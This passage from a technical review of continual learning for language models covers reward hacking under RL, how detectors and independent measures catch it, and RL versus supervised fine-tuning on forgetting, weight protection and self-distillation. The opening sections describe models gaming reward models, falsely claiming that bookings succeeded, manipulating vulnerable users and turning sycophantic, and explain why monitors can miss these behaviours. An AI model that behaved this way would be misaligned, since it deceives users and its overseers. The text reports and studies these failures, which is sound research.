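The same study provides a test of the bug-report idea. Baldo and colleagues turned the exploits they had found in counselling into about 15,000 new training pairs and retrained the reward model on these and the original 30,000. Its accuracy on test data hardly changed. When they trained the counselling model on the new reward, quality again rose and then fell, mostly because of different exploits. Letting the model hold multi-turn conversations with a simulated patient did not prevent hacking either. Fixing known faults therefore gives little assurance that new ones won't appear, so repairs have to continue for as long as training does.

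Dynalize can detect a pattern only after it appears in the model's outputs. It would probably be slow to find behaviour aimed at a small group, because each check covers 16 prompts and requires evidence from at least two of them. If each prompt came from a different user and 2% of users were vulnerable, only about 4% of checks would include two or more vulnerable users. That would probably happen at least once over the 40 checks in a run, but the reviewing model would still have to recognise the manipulation. A false claim that a booking succeeded looks like a good answer unless the reviewing model can also see the error from the tool. Baldo and colleagues tested Dynalize on single tasks with fixed reward models, so its performance on live reactions to a general assistant is unknown.

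### Independent measures and limits

Developers also need evidence of quality that is not part of the reward. Wahi describes a production system in which an automated judge rated how well a model explained software defects. A revised prompt raised the pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by using vocabulary that the judge scored highly, but the system's precision in identifying defects, which was measured separately, did not change. Nobody had updated any weights, so systems that learn by rewriting their instructions need such checks too.

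The right independent measure depends on the hack. A developer could detect the false bookings by comparing a random sample of conversations with the airline's records. To detect targeted manipulation, it would have to examine results for different kinds of user, because the harm is not visible in the average. After the GPT-4o failure, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its release process and committed to blocking a release over qualitative concerns even when A/B tests look good.

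A measure can lose its independence through repeated use. If a developer tests several checkpoints a day and always releases the one with the best score, it selects for models that exploit the test, even though the score never enters the reward. Wahi therefore treats selection as a form of optimisation. The developer can reduce this pressure by using some measures only as alarms that prompt an investigation when they change.

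Limiting how far the model moves is simpler, but it does not make the reward more accurate. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty, which penalizes the model for diverging from its starting point, acted like stopping training early. At any given distance from that starting point, the true score was the same with or without the penalty, although they caution that this may depend on their training settings. The developer still needs an independent measure to know where the true score peaks.

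A limit on the model's distance from an earlier version is also harder to set when training never ends. If the developer measures from the original model, the limit will eventually prevent the model from adapting further. If the developer measures from the latest release, each update stays small, but the total distance from the original can keep growing.

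## Does reinforcement learning protect what a model already knows?

How far a model has moved from its earlier versions also affects what it forgets. Several studies have found that a model forgets less when it learns by RL than by SFT. This is the strongest technical argument for using RL to keep a deployed model learning. Later experiments show that the protection has limits, and researchers disagree about what causes it.

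### The same new skill with less forgetting

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained copies of Qwen 2.5 3B on one task each: mathematics, science questions or using software tools. Some copies learned by SFT and others by GRPO, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. They tested each copy on six unrelated benchmarks covering common sense, factual knowledge, instruction following and programming.

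Such a comparison can be unfair, because a model that has learned less will usually have forgotten less too. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore trained dozens of copies with different settings and compared the best trade-offs between learning and forgetting that each method reached. At the same score on the new task, the RL models kept more of their old abilities. Their scores on the old benchmarks hardly changed as they learned the new task. The SFT models' old scores fell as they learned, most of all when the new task was mathematics, where even a small gain came with a large drop. A robot-control model with seven billion parameters showed the same pattern in simulation when it was trained to pick up a can and then tested on opening and closing drawers.

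To find out why, they looked for a measurement that would predict forgetting under both methods. This required many training runs, so they used a toy task. A small network first learned to recognise items of clothing and to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, then trained further on the digits alone. Any even digit was a correct answer for an image of an even digit, so the task had many equally good solutions, as most language tasks do.

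The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original and trained networks, measured on the new task. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, and SFT and RL fell on the same curve. Measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34% to 58%. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71%.

If forgetting depends on how far the model moves from where it started, SFT should also forget little when its examples keep the model close. In the toy task, Shenfeld and colleagues could calculate the "oracle" labels that gave perfect accuracy with the smallest KL divergence. SFT on these labels caused less forgetting than RL, and SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained network did as well as RL. So SFT can preserve old knowledge at least as well as RL, given the right examples. RL's advantage is that it tends to find a nearby solution without anyone having to calculate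 one.

### Why RL tends to stay close

The KL divergence of a new model from an old one, over all possible answers y, is:

KL(new‖old) = Σ new(y) · ln(new(y) / old(y))

Suppose a model gives one wrong answer with probability 0.6 and two right answers with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1. Both right answers earn the same reward, so RL can reach perfect accuracy without changing their relative probabilities. It can remove the wrong answer and rescale the right ones to 0.75 and 0.25. The divergence is then 0.75 × ln(0.75/0.3) + 0.25 × ln(0.25/0.1) ≈ 0.92 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms).

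Now suppose an SFT dataset contains only the rarer right answer. The trained model gives that answer every time, and the divergence is ln(1/0.1) = 2.30 nats. Both models are always right, but the SFT model's divergence is two and a half times as large.

A perfectly accurate model must be at least 0.92 nats from the original. In general, the minimum distance is ln(1/p), where p is the probability that the original model answers correctly. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy-gradient training with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the perfectly accurate model closest to the original. The proof assumes that if the model can represent two policies, it can also represent any mixture of them, which is not generally true of neural networks.

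The proof also uses KL in the opposite direction from the forgetting law, so it does not fully explain the law. The proof concerns KL(new‖old), which is large when the new model often does something the old one rarely did. The law, which was found to fit the experiments, uses KL(old‖new), which is large when the new model rarely does something the old one often did.

In the example, KL(old‖new) is infinite for both trained models because they never give the wrong answer that the original gave 60% of the time. If each model instead gives a 1% probability to every answer it abandons, KL(old‖new) is 2.09 nats for the rescaled model and 3.25 for the SFT model, so the rescaled model is closer to the original in both orders of KL.

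The two directions of KL divergence can also disagree about which method changed the model more. Suppose RL reduces the probability of the wrong answer to one in a million, while SFT stops early, with 5% on the wrong answer, 5% on the common right one and 90% on the rare one. KL(new‖old) is 0.92 for RL and 1.76 for SFT, but KL(old‖new) is 7.6 for RL and 1.8 for SFT. By the law, which uses KL(old‖new), RL should then cause more forgetting, although thoroughly unlearning a mistake need not harm anything else. In the toy task, the choice of direction made little difference, since KL(new‖old) explained 93% of the variation. Shenfeld and colleagues compared the two directions only in that task, and they say that nobody yet knows why a larger divergence on a new task should damage old abilities.

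### On-policy data or selective updates?

Unlike SFT, RL trains on the model's own outputs, learns from wrong answers as well as right ones, and often includes a KL penalty. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Retaining by Doing* that the first of these differences, the use of on-policy data, protects existing abilities. They trained Llama and Qwen models on one task at a time and measured the average change in accuracy on the other tasks, along with a mathematics benchmark and two safety tests. The SFT examples came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The table shows the results for the larger models, in percentage points. A negative loss means that the other abilities improved.

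| Model and new task | SFT gain | SFT loss elsewhere | GRPO gain | GRPO loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction following | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instruction following | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
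| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Removing the KL penalty from GRPO barely changed this trade-off, except when Llama models learned instruction following. REINFORCE, an older method that does not compare answers within a group, learned less than GRPO but forgot almost as little in most cases. In a similar test by Shenfeld and colleagues, a method that trained only on the model's own correct answers behaved like GRPO, while one that learned from right and wrong answers written by others behaved like SFT. The protection therefore does not come from learning from mistakes.

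Chen and colleagues explain the role of on-policy data with a simulation in which each ability is a peak in a probability distribution. SFT moves probability to the new examples from elsewhere in the distribution, including the old peak. RL mostly moves a peak that already lies in the right direction and leaves the old one in place. By the time each method had largely learned the new skill, the SFT version had lost 12% of its overlap with the old peak and the RL version almost none. RL's advantage depended on the model having a spare peak to move. With only one peak, RL lost slightly more than SFT (70% against 64%). RL also began to cause forgetting when the new skill was far from anything the model already did.

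Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, prefer a different explanation. GRPO makes no update when every answer to a prompt earns the same reward, so the model doesn't change on questions it always or never gets right. SFT pushes the model towards the given answer in both cases. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that answers questions about images, on seven tasks in a row. By the end, accuracy had fallen from its peak by an average of 10.4 points with SFT and 2.3 points with GRPO. On MMLU-Pro, a hard test of general knowledge, SFT cut the score from 47.5% to 30.6%, while it was 48.3% after GRPO.

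The evidence for selective updates is weaker than the evidence for on-policy data. The method that trained on all of the model's correct answers caused little forgetting, even though it kept updating on questions the model always got right. Lai and colleagues also tried discarding every question on which the model had no success before training. Forgetting rose from 2.3 to 4.5 points, though it should not have increased if those questions contributed only noise.

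On-policy data cannot be the whole explanation either. Shenfeld and colleagues' reasoning implies that training on correct answers sampled from the original model should produce exactly the nearest solution, which in the example was 0.75 and 0.25. When Chen and colleagues used SFT on such data to teach general knowledge to a one-billion-parameter Llama model, it lost 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 28.9 when it learned from another model's answers. The model trained on its own answers also diverged from the original nearly ten times as much as the GRPO version did. Training moved it well past the nearest solution, perhaps because it saw the same few answers repeatedly.

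Generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data removed most of the forgetting. This is encouraging for live RL, where the data always lag slightly behind the model.

### Exceptions to the forgetting law

KL divergence has predicted forgetting less reliably outside the original experiments. Across all the models and methods that Chen and colleagues tested, its correlation with forgetting was 0.52, or an R² of about 0.27, though they fitted a straight line where Shenfeld and colleagues had fitted a curve. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports a moderate positive correlation on one dataset and often a negative one on another, but each figure comes from only six training runs.

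Two other studies found cases that distance alone cannot explain. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), the RL model retained more than the SFT model even though its outputs had diverged further from the original model's. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) compared two models that had drifted by almost exactly the same amount on another measure of distance, and found that one retained 83% of its earlier performance and the other 95%.

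Divergence still seems useful as a warning sign. If it jumps after an update, developers have good reason to test old abilities, but a small divergence doesn't show that those abilities are intact.

### The learning rate may matter more

Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) tested the effect of on-policy data more directly in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*. They used distillation, in which a small student model learns to match a larger teacher's probabilities for each token. The student can learn from text generated by the teacher or by the student itself, with everything else unchanged. In the main experiments, the student was a one-billion-parameter Llama model.

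Using on-policy data made little difference to how much the student forgot. At the lower of two learning rates, average scores on seven unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points. At a rate five times higher, they fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points, with or without on-policy data. When the training objective was one of the two directions of KL divergence, both rates led to about the same accuracy on the new task, so the student could have avoided most of the forgetting and still learned the task about as well.

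Developers can easily miss forgetting if they judge a run only by the new task. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) found that SFT runs within three points of the best new-task score could differ sharply in how much they forgot, and that some lost more than 12 points of earlier ability.

Differences in learning rate cast doubt on part of the case for RL. Lai and colleagues used a learning rate for SFT ten times the one they used for RL, so some of the difference they found may come from the size of the steps. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) found that SFT changed the weights far more than RL in every layer, and suggested that RL might do the overwriting if its updates were larger than SFT's. The results of Shenfeld and colleagues are less vulnerable to this problem because they searched over many settings for both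 methods. In the experiments of Chen and colleagues, a lower learning rate reduced forgetting under SFT, but the model then failed to reach the same accuracy on the new task, even with more training.

The distillation result may also be compatible with RL's Razor. In distillation, the teacher sets the probabilities the student must match, so the student reaches much the same solution whichever text it learns from. In ordinary SFT and RL, the choice of examples matters a great deal because the data help determine which of many good solutions the model reaches. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) used SFT to train a smaller Qwen model and a Gemma model, which is from a different family, on solutions written by Qwen3-32B. The Qwen model forgot much less than the Gemma model and even beat the RL models on one difficult science benchmark.

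### RL forgets on newer tasks

Luo, Wang and colleagues argue in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) that earlier tests made RL look better than it is. Lai and colleagues had used datasets two to seven years older than the model, so the model may have seen similar material in pretraining. Luo and colleagues chose five image-based tasks from datasets released between May and October 2025: medical questions, finding the shortest route through a grid, geometry, jigsaw-like puzzles and financial charts. Before training on these tasks, the model did poorly on most of them and generally assigned lower probabilities to their correct answers than to those in the older benchmark.

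They trained Qwen3-VL models of three sizes on the tasks in that order. GSPO is closely related to GRPO but clips the probability ratio of the whole answer instead of each token's. CPO (Continual Policy Optimization) is their own method. The table gives average accuracy on the five tasks, measured right after the model learned each one and again at the end of the sequence.

| Method | 2 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
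|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 57.5 → 35.3 | 62.8 → 40.3 | 62.6 → 42.6 |
| GRPO | 55.9 → 44.3 | 59.3 → 48.5 | 66.1 → 56.6 |
| GSPO | 64.7 → 49.9 | 70.1 → 55.9 | 69.4 → 55.6 |
| CPO | 65.3 → 53.8 | 69.7 → 67.3 | 69.2 → 67.5 |

Standard RL lost 9 to 15 points, but it still forgot less than SFT, which lost 20 to 22. The comparison is confounded, though, because the SFT models learned to answer directly, while the RL models reasoned in writing first.

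RL also damaged abilities the models had before any of this training. On eleven general benchmarks, the average score of the four-billion-parameter model fell from 59.5 to 53.1 with GRPO and to 50.9 with GSPO.

Much of the loss came from the route-finding task. With GSPO, the four-billion-parameter model reached 85.9% accuracy on this task but ended at 43.2%, a drop that accounts for 60% of the model's total loss in accuracy. The scoring probably exaggerates the underlying change, because a route counts as correct only if every step is right. On an eight-step route, a drop in accuracy per step from 98% to 90% would cut the success rate from 85% to 43%.

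### Limiting drift on old tasks

GRPO's usual KL penalty compares the new and old models on prompts from the current task. Luo and colleagues argue that this is the wrong place to look, because a model can stay close to its old behaviour on geometry while its answers to medical questions change. They prove a bound on forgetting that uses the old task's prompts instead:

change in average reward on the old task ≤ B · √(H · D / 2)

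B is the difference between the highest and lowest possible reward, and H is the maximum length of an answer in tokens. D is the average KL(old‖new) per token when the old model answers prompts from the old task and the new model scores the same text. The proof bounds the change in reward by the change in the probabilities of whole answers, and bounds that change by their KL divergence, which is the sum of the divergences at each token.

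If D is small enough, the model cannot have forgotten much, but the bound is very loose for long answers. With rewards between 0 and 1 and answers of up to 2,048 tokens, as in these experiments, D must be below about 0.00001 nats to guarantee a loss of no more than 10 points. At 0.001 nats, the bound allows a loss of more than 100 points, so it guarantees nothing. Developers can use the bound to decide what to measure, but not to decide how much drift is acceptable.

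Luo and colleagues' results show less forgetting with the usual KL penalty, although they state that it fails to reduce forgetting. With the penalty, the four-billion-parameter model lost 6.5 points instead of 10.9 and finished with higher accuracy. The two-billion-parameter model also lost less, but it had learned so much less that its final accuracy was lower than without the penalty. This test is not direct evidence against RL's Razor, because Shenfeld and colleagues trained their RL models without a KL penalty.

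### How Continual Policy Optimization works

The obvious way to limit drift on old tasks is to keep their prompts and measure D during training. Luo and colleagues wanted a method that works when the developer can no longer use the old data, for example because of privacy rules. They start from an approximation that holds for small changes to the weights:

D ≈ ½ · Σₖ Fₖ · (change in weight k)²

Fₖ is the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the model's answers on the old task react to weight k. Calculating it would again require old prompts, so CPO uses a substitute. Weights that strongly affect the answers to a task tend to move furthest while the model learns that task. Ranking weights by how far they moved therefore gives a rough ranking by Fₖ, provided that the reward pushes on the important weights with similar consistency. The method has four steps:

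1. Train the model on the first task with ordinary GSPO.
2. Compare the weights before and after. In each weight matrix, mark those that moved furthest as protected. The experiments marked 2.5% for the two larger models and 10% for the smallest.
3. Train on the next task with an added penalty of 100 times the average distance that the protected weights have moved since the last task ended.
4. Mark the weights that moved furthest during this task, add them to the protected set, and repeat for each new task.

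CPO cut the loss from 14.1 to 2.4 points in the four-billion-parameter model and from 13.8 to 1.8 in the largest, while learning each new task about as well as GSPO. The smallest model benefited much less and still lost 11.5 points. The four-billion-parameter model's score on the general benchmarks rose from 59.5 to 64.3, although its score on RealworldQA, a test about everyday scenes, fell from 68.2 to 49.4.

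CPO depends on both the choice of protected weights and the form of the penalty. In the four-billion-parameter model, final accuracy was 55.9% with no protection, 56.2% with a random set of protected weights, and 67.3% with the full method. A penalty on squared distance, which the approximation suggests, reached only 57.4%. A squared penalty barely discourages small movements, so many protected weights each moved a little and the changes added up. The theory therefore explains the idea behind CPO better than the success of this version.

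CPO would also need changes before it could run in a live product. It has to be told when one task ends and the next begins, but users send all kinds of requests at once. And the set of protected weights only grows. At 2.5% per task, it could cover every weight after 40 tasks, which might leave the model unable to learn anything new.

### How far the results conflict

Lai et al. and Luo et al. both trained models on a sequence of tasks, so we can compare how much of each model's improvement survived. The figures for Luo et al. are for the four-billion-parameter model.

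| Study and method | Points gained on new tasks | Points later lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lai and colleagues, SFT | 14.9 | 10.4 | 70% |
| Lai and colleagues, GRPO | 12.8 | 2.3 | 18% |
| Luo and colleagues, SFT | 28.0 | 22.5 | 80% |
| Luo and colleagues, GRPO | 24.9 | 10.9 | 44% |
| Luo and colleagues, GSPO | 35.6 | 14.1 | 40% |

In both studies, RL caused less forgetting than SFT. The amount of forgetting under RL differed between the studies, partly because Luo and colleagues' models had more new learning to lose, but those models also lost a larger share of it.

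Lai and colleagues trained on seven tasks in sequence and found little forgetting, while Luo and colleagues found that the route-finding score fell from 85.9% to 59.6% after one more task. Training on a sequence instead of a single task therefore does not explain the difference.

Unfamiliar tasks are a better explanation, and RL's Razor would predict their effect. If the original model succeeds with probability p, the nearest perfect solution is ln(1/p) nats away, so the distance grows as p falls. In the older benchmark, the model initially scored 90.5% on a set of school science questions. If it had that chance on every question, the minimum distance would be 0.10 nats. The four-billion-parameter model initially scored 20.8% on the route-finding task, where the same assumption gives a minimum of 1.57 nats. RL can reach the nearest solution and still move the model a long way, as it did in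 the simulation by Chen and colleagues when the new skill was distant.

The learning rate is another possible cause. Luo and colleagues trained with RL at five times the rate that Lai and colleagues used. Nobody has yet run the old and new tasks at the same rate, so it is unclear how much of the extra forgetting comes from unfamiliar data and how much from the higher learning rate.

RL is therefore probably safe for improving skills a deployed model already has and riskier for teaching it new ones, which is where continual learning would be most valuable. These experiments all used rewards from automatic checks. Users' reactions are noisier, so training on them would probably move a model further from its starting point for the same improvement.

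### Replay and other remedies

In a live product, a model gets regular practice at common abilities, but not at those few people use. The usual remedy is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training data. Lai and colleagues tested it on a three-billion-parameter model learning three tasks. When old examples made up 25% of the data, forgetting under SFT fell from 4.4 to 2.8 points, but average accuracy also fell, from 70.5% to 69.9%. Under GRPO without replay, forgetting was 0.4 points and average accuracy was 74.4%.

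*On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) replaces the stored answers with the model's own. After each task, the model answers prompts from past tasks, and the trainer mixes the model's most confident answers into the next round of SFT. This keeps the replayed data close to what the model already does. Self-distillation may also help. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that it balances learning and forgetting better than GRPO.

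Some models may not need special protection against forgetting. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found that robot-control models trained by RL on one task after another forgot little without it. But forgetting returned when any one of several conditions was missing, such as the use of a large pretrained model.

Replay is harder with live RL than with SFT. A developer can have the current model answer an old request again, but has to score the new answer with an automatic check or a reward model instead of the user's reaction. Measuring drift is easier, because the quantity D in the bound can be computed without a reward. The developer can keep a set of old requests that covers rare and common abilities, have a trusted earlier checkpoint answer them, and calculate how much the probabilities of those answers have changed after each update. If they change sharply for one kind of request, the developer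 can test that ability before releasing the new version.

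## Can a model learn from one user's small amount of experience?

Even a training method that causes no forgetting needs data, and one person provides very little. Cursor's Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. An office worker who gives an agent 20 tasks a week would need about 385,000 years to produce as many as Tab handles in a day. A model that adapts to one worker therefore has to learn much more from each task than RL usually does.

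### At most one bit per task

A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit of information, however long the task takes. If the model succeeds with probability p, the average information in the reward is:

H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

A pass-or-fail result provides the most information, one bit on average, when the model succeeds half the time. This average falls to 0.47 bits at a 90% success rate and 0.08 bits at 99% because the result is more predictable, so a model learns little from repeating a task it already does well.

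*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Toby Ord, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) compares how much information a model gets from RL and from pretraining. For most of pretraining, each token gives the model about 3 bits. A pass-or-fail RL episode gives at most 1 bit in total, which is 0.0001 bits per token if the episode is 10,000 tokens long and a millionth of a bit per token if it is a million. By these figures, a year of pass-or-fail results on 20 tasks a week gives at most 1,040 bits, about as much as 350 tokens of text, or roughly 260 words.

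Ord cautions that these are upper limits, and a model may learn less from either kind of training. A reward for partial success can carry more than one bit. One bit about whether a task succeeded may also be more useful than many bits about the wording of a web comment. He suspects that the shortage of information mainly makes RL narrow, so a model improves at the tasks it practises and little else.

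A laboratory can compensate for limited experience by resetting a task and running it many times, but a worker's real tasks rarely allow this. Patel notes that products that learn online have so far used millions of users' experience to train one shared model, and that none has learned different things for different people.

Users give agents richer information than a pass or a fail. In an example from *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a user tells an agent, "you should have checked the file first." Converting that comment into a reward of −1 records the user's dissatisfaction but loses the advice to check the file.

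### Learning from a better-informed copy

Language models can often follow such advice when it is in their context. On-policy self-distillation tries to make the improvement permanent:

1. The model, called the student, receives a request x and writes an answer y.
2. The system collects some feedback f, such as the user's reply, an error message, a worked solution or notes from past tasks.
3. A copy of the model, called the teacher, receives both x and f. It doesn't write a new answer. It goes through the student's answer and calculates, at each position, how likely it would have made every possible next token.
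4. The trainer moves the student, which doesn't see f, towards the teacher's probabilities.

The loss, which training tries to reduce, adds up the differences between the two at every position t:

L(θ) = Σₜ KL( π(· | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ‖ π*(· | x, f, y₁…yₜ₋₁) )

Here π gives the student's next-token probabilities and π* gives the teacher's. The teacher stays fixed during each update, because otherwise training could reduce the loss by making the teacher ignore the feedback.

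In an example from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Qwen3-8B was asked for a Python function that returns the numbers from 1 to n, and it wrote `range(1, n + 1)`. The feedback was "Don't include n." The teacher's predictions differed from the model's code at the part that made the range include n and matched most of the rest.

Suppose the student gave "+ 1" a probability of 80% at that position and a closing bracket 20%, while the teacher gives them 10% and 90% respectively. The loss there is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.1) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.9) ≈ 1.36 nats. The loss is zero wherever the student and teacher assign the same probabilities, so the update mostly affects the mistake, whereas GRPO would lower the probability of the whole function.

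### Is this still reinforcement learning?

Reducing this loss amounts to a policy-gradient update in which every possible token has its own advantage:

A = ln(teacher's probability / student's probability)

In the example, the advantage is −2.08 for "+ 1" and +1.50 for the bracket. The model can learn from a single attempt, even if it has never succeeded at the task.

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) shows that the method's loss implies a reward, although no numerical reward appears in it. When RL includes a KL penalty of strength β, the ideal new policy multiplies each answer's old probability by exp(r/β), where r is the reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives r = β · ln(new/old) plus a constant. If the teacher behaves like that ideal policy, the log ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's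 can serve as the reward. JitRL, the memory method that adjusts a frozen model's logits, uses the same relationship to compute new probabilities from estimated rewards.

The weak point of self-distillation is its assumption about the teacher. A software test's result doesn't depend on the model's judgment, but self-distillation rewards agreement with the teacher even when the teacher is wrong. Shenfeld and colleagues checked the assumption on a task that required choosing the right software tool. Qwen2.5-7B was right 42% of the time alone and 100% of the time when given an expert's demonstration. With the demonstration, its outputs also stayed closer to the original model's than those of a model trained by SFT on the demonstrations (0.68 nats against 1.26). However, each demonstration contained a correct answer to the question, which users' replies seldom provide.

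### Faster learning on problems and facts

The best evidence that self-distillation needs fewer attempts comes from programming contest problems, where failed tests produce detailed error messages. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Qwen3-8B trained with self-distillation reached 48.8% accuracy on 131 recent problems, compared with 41.2% with GRPO. It matched GRPO's final score after generating a quarter as many answers.

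The same study trained the model on one very hard problem at a time. The original model had less than a 3% chance of solving any one of them in 64 tries. Ordinary RL would have learned nothing before the first success. Self-distillation learned from the error messages of failed attempts and found solutions in about a third as many tries as repeated sampling. This is close to learning from a single user's problem, except that the model could keep submitting answers until one worked.

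Shenfeld and colleagues used expert demonstrations as the feedback. They taught one seven-billion-parameter model science questions, tool use and medical reasoning in sequence, and it kept each skill as it learned the next. With supervised fine-tuning, performance on a skill fell once training moved on to another.

They also taught the model about natural disasters that had happened after its pretraining. It got every detail right on 89% of questions, compared with 80% after SFT. On indirect questions, such as which countries had needed aid, it scored 98%, compared with 80%. Training stored the facts in the model's weights, but a model given the right article in its context scored slightly higher, at 91% and 100%.

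The articles came to about 200,000 tokens and the questions and answers made from them to about five times that, so this was not a small amount of data. Self-distillation also took 2.5 times as much computation as supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and about four times as long. Its results depend on how well the model uses its context. On the science questions, it did worse than SFT in a model with 3 billion parameters, but scored four points higher at 7 billion and seven points higher at 14 billion.

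### What a few dozen replies can teach

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) used the user's next message as feedback to train a model in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*. In their test closest to a single user's experience, Qwen3-4B wrote summaries for a simulated user who liked concise, casual, beginner-friendly text. A judge preferred the trained model's summaries to the original model's more than 85% of the time after 50 interactions, and more than 95% after 200. In another run, the researchers reversed the user's preferences after 250 interactions, and the model soon switched to the opposite style. An eight-billion-parameter model learned three compatible preferences one after another, with 500 interactions for each, and kept the earlier ones.

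A worker who does 20 tasks a week, with two or three replies each, would produce 50 interactions in about a week. But a preference for short, casual answers is easy to learn. Kleine Buening and colleagues also gave the untrained model a written description of the user, and in the main test this worked about as well as training. Training would still spare the user from writing the description and use less of the model's context. Qwen3-8B both simulated the user and judged the summaries, so the result also depends on how closely that model resembles a person.

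Training on real users' conversations produced smaller gains. The researchers used 14,000 WildChat conversations, containing about 50,000 replies, that others had selected for containing feedback. Qwen3-8B's score on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and its score on IFEval, a test of following exact instructions, rose from 83.9% to 85.0%. With the same number of randomly chosen conversations, the scores were 50.7% and 84.5%, and performance on hard mathematics and coding requests fell slightly. The original answers came from older ChatGPT models, so the training was off-policy.

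Unrelated user replies seem to do little harm. When a user followed a request for an email with "What is 27*4?", the teacher's probabilities for the email hardly changed, so the advantages stayed near zero. A system that had to label each reply as good or bad could easily have mislabeled this one.

*OpenClaw-RL* combines self-distillation with an ordinary reward. Its personal agent runs on the user's own device and sends each exchange to a training server. There, a separate judge model reads the user's reply, votes several times on whether the agent's action was good (+1), bad (−1) or neither (0), and takes the majority. If the reply contains a real correction, the judge also writes it up as a short hint for the teacher. The loss for each token is a weighted sum:

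loss = w₁ · (policy-gradient loss from the vote) + w₂ · (self-distillation loss from the hint)

A reply like "Thanks, looks good" produces a vote but no hint. The agent can therefore learn from more of its work through votes, but it learns more from each hint. Wang and colleagues report that the agent adapted to each user's preferences in about 10.3 sessions, faster than systems that stored memories or rewrote their own skills. Here too, the users were simulated, in this case from different professions, and the agent mostly learned how they liked their work done.

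### Turning experience into lessons first

A transcript is a poor substitute for a hint when nobody has said what went wrong. Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, therefore have the model write its own lessons. Their system, from Microsoft, needs no reward and works in rounds:

1. The deployed model plays a set of games, and the system saves the transcripts.
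2. The model reads 15 to 50 of them in turn and adds general lessons to a growing list.
3. The system takes positions from other saved games. At each one, the student chooses a move without the lessons, and a frozen copy that has the lessons scores the student's choice.
4. The trainer moves the student towards the copy, then releases it to play again.

Training happens entirely on the server, using saved positions, so it never has to reset the user's environment.

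The test used two small puzzle games whose rules the model had to work out for itself. In Sokoban, where the player pushes a box onto a target, a four-billion-parameter Qwen model won 7.5% of games at first. Putting raw transcripts in its context raised this to 10.9%, and putting the lessons there raised it to 18.2%. After training, with neither in its context, the model won 21.4% of games if the teacher had used the lessons but only 7.8% if the teacher had used the transcripts.

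The model learned more from its own lessons than from a stronger model's. In Frozen Lake, a game in which the player must cross a grid without falling into a hole, a 1.7-billion-parameter model won 31.1% of games after training on its own lessons and 22.7% after training on lessons from a four-billion-parameter model. Perhaps the larger model's strategies were too hard for the smaller one to carry out. If the result holds more widely, a firm cannot rely on a strong model to write lessons for a smaller one.

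A few dozen games were enough for Dong and colleagues to write the lessons, but they trained on 1,280 or 6,400 games in each round to move the lessons into the weights. At 20 tasks a week, one worker would take more than a year to supply even 1,280. Each office task would supply more positions to train on, because office tasks are longer than these games, which lasted at most five turns. Even so, a worker would have useful notes long before there was enough material to train this way.

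### A contrary result

In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that self-distillation could learn a task quickly and then ruin the model. They trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking on mathematics, science, tool use and coding, in that order. For self-distillation, the teacher saw a correct solution that the model had produced earlier. The table shows accuracy on mathematics and tool-use tests after each stage when the teacher's weights were frozen.

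| Last task trained | Mathematics, GRPO | Mathematics, self-distillation | Tool use, GRPO | Tool use, self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 | 48.9 | 48.9 |
| Mathematics | 44.7 | 56.4 | 50.5 | 52.1 |
| Science | 54.9 | 49.3 | 52.1 | 48.5 |
| Tool use | 56.2 | 41.1 | 58.7 | 37.4 |
| Coding | 57.3 | 34.4 | 57.7 | 9.9 |

Self-distillation at first gained twice as much as GRPO on mathematics, then lost almost all of that gain. Tool use got worse even during the stage meant to teach it. The sequence of stages probably caused this, since self-distillation on tool use alone raised accuracy to 55.5%.

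A teacher that followed the student did even worse. When the teacher's weights moved 5% of the way towards the student's after each step, average accuracy on ten benchmarks fell to nearly zero during the third stage. The model endlessly repeated the command that puts a box around a final answer, which the mathematics and science tasks had required but the tool-use tasks did not. Wang and colleagues describe a loop in which the student writes the command, the teacher (by now partly a copy of the student) gives it a high probability, and the next update makes the student more likely to write it.

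A frozen teacher avoids that loop but becomes outdated. In mathematics training alone, replacing the teacher's weights every ten steps and freezing them in between worked better than either extreme. Wang and colleagues also prove that the teacher's target is usually further from the original model than the nearest policy with the same success rate. If the KL account of forgetting is right, training toward that target should cause more forgetting.

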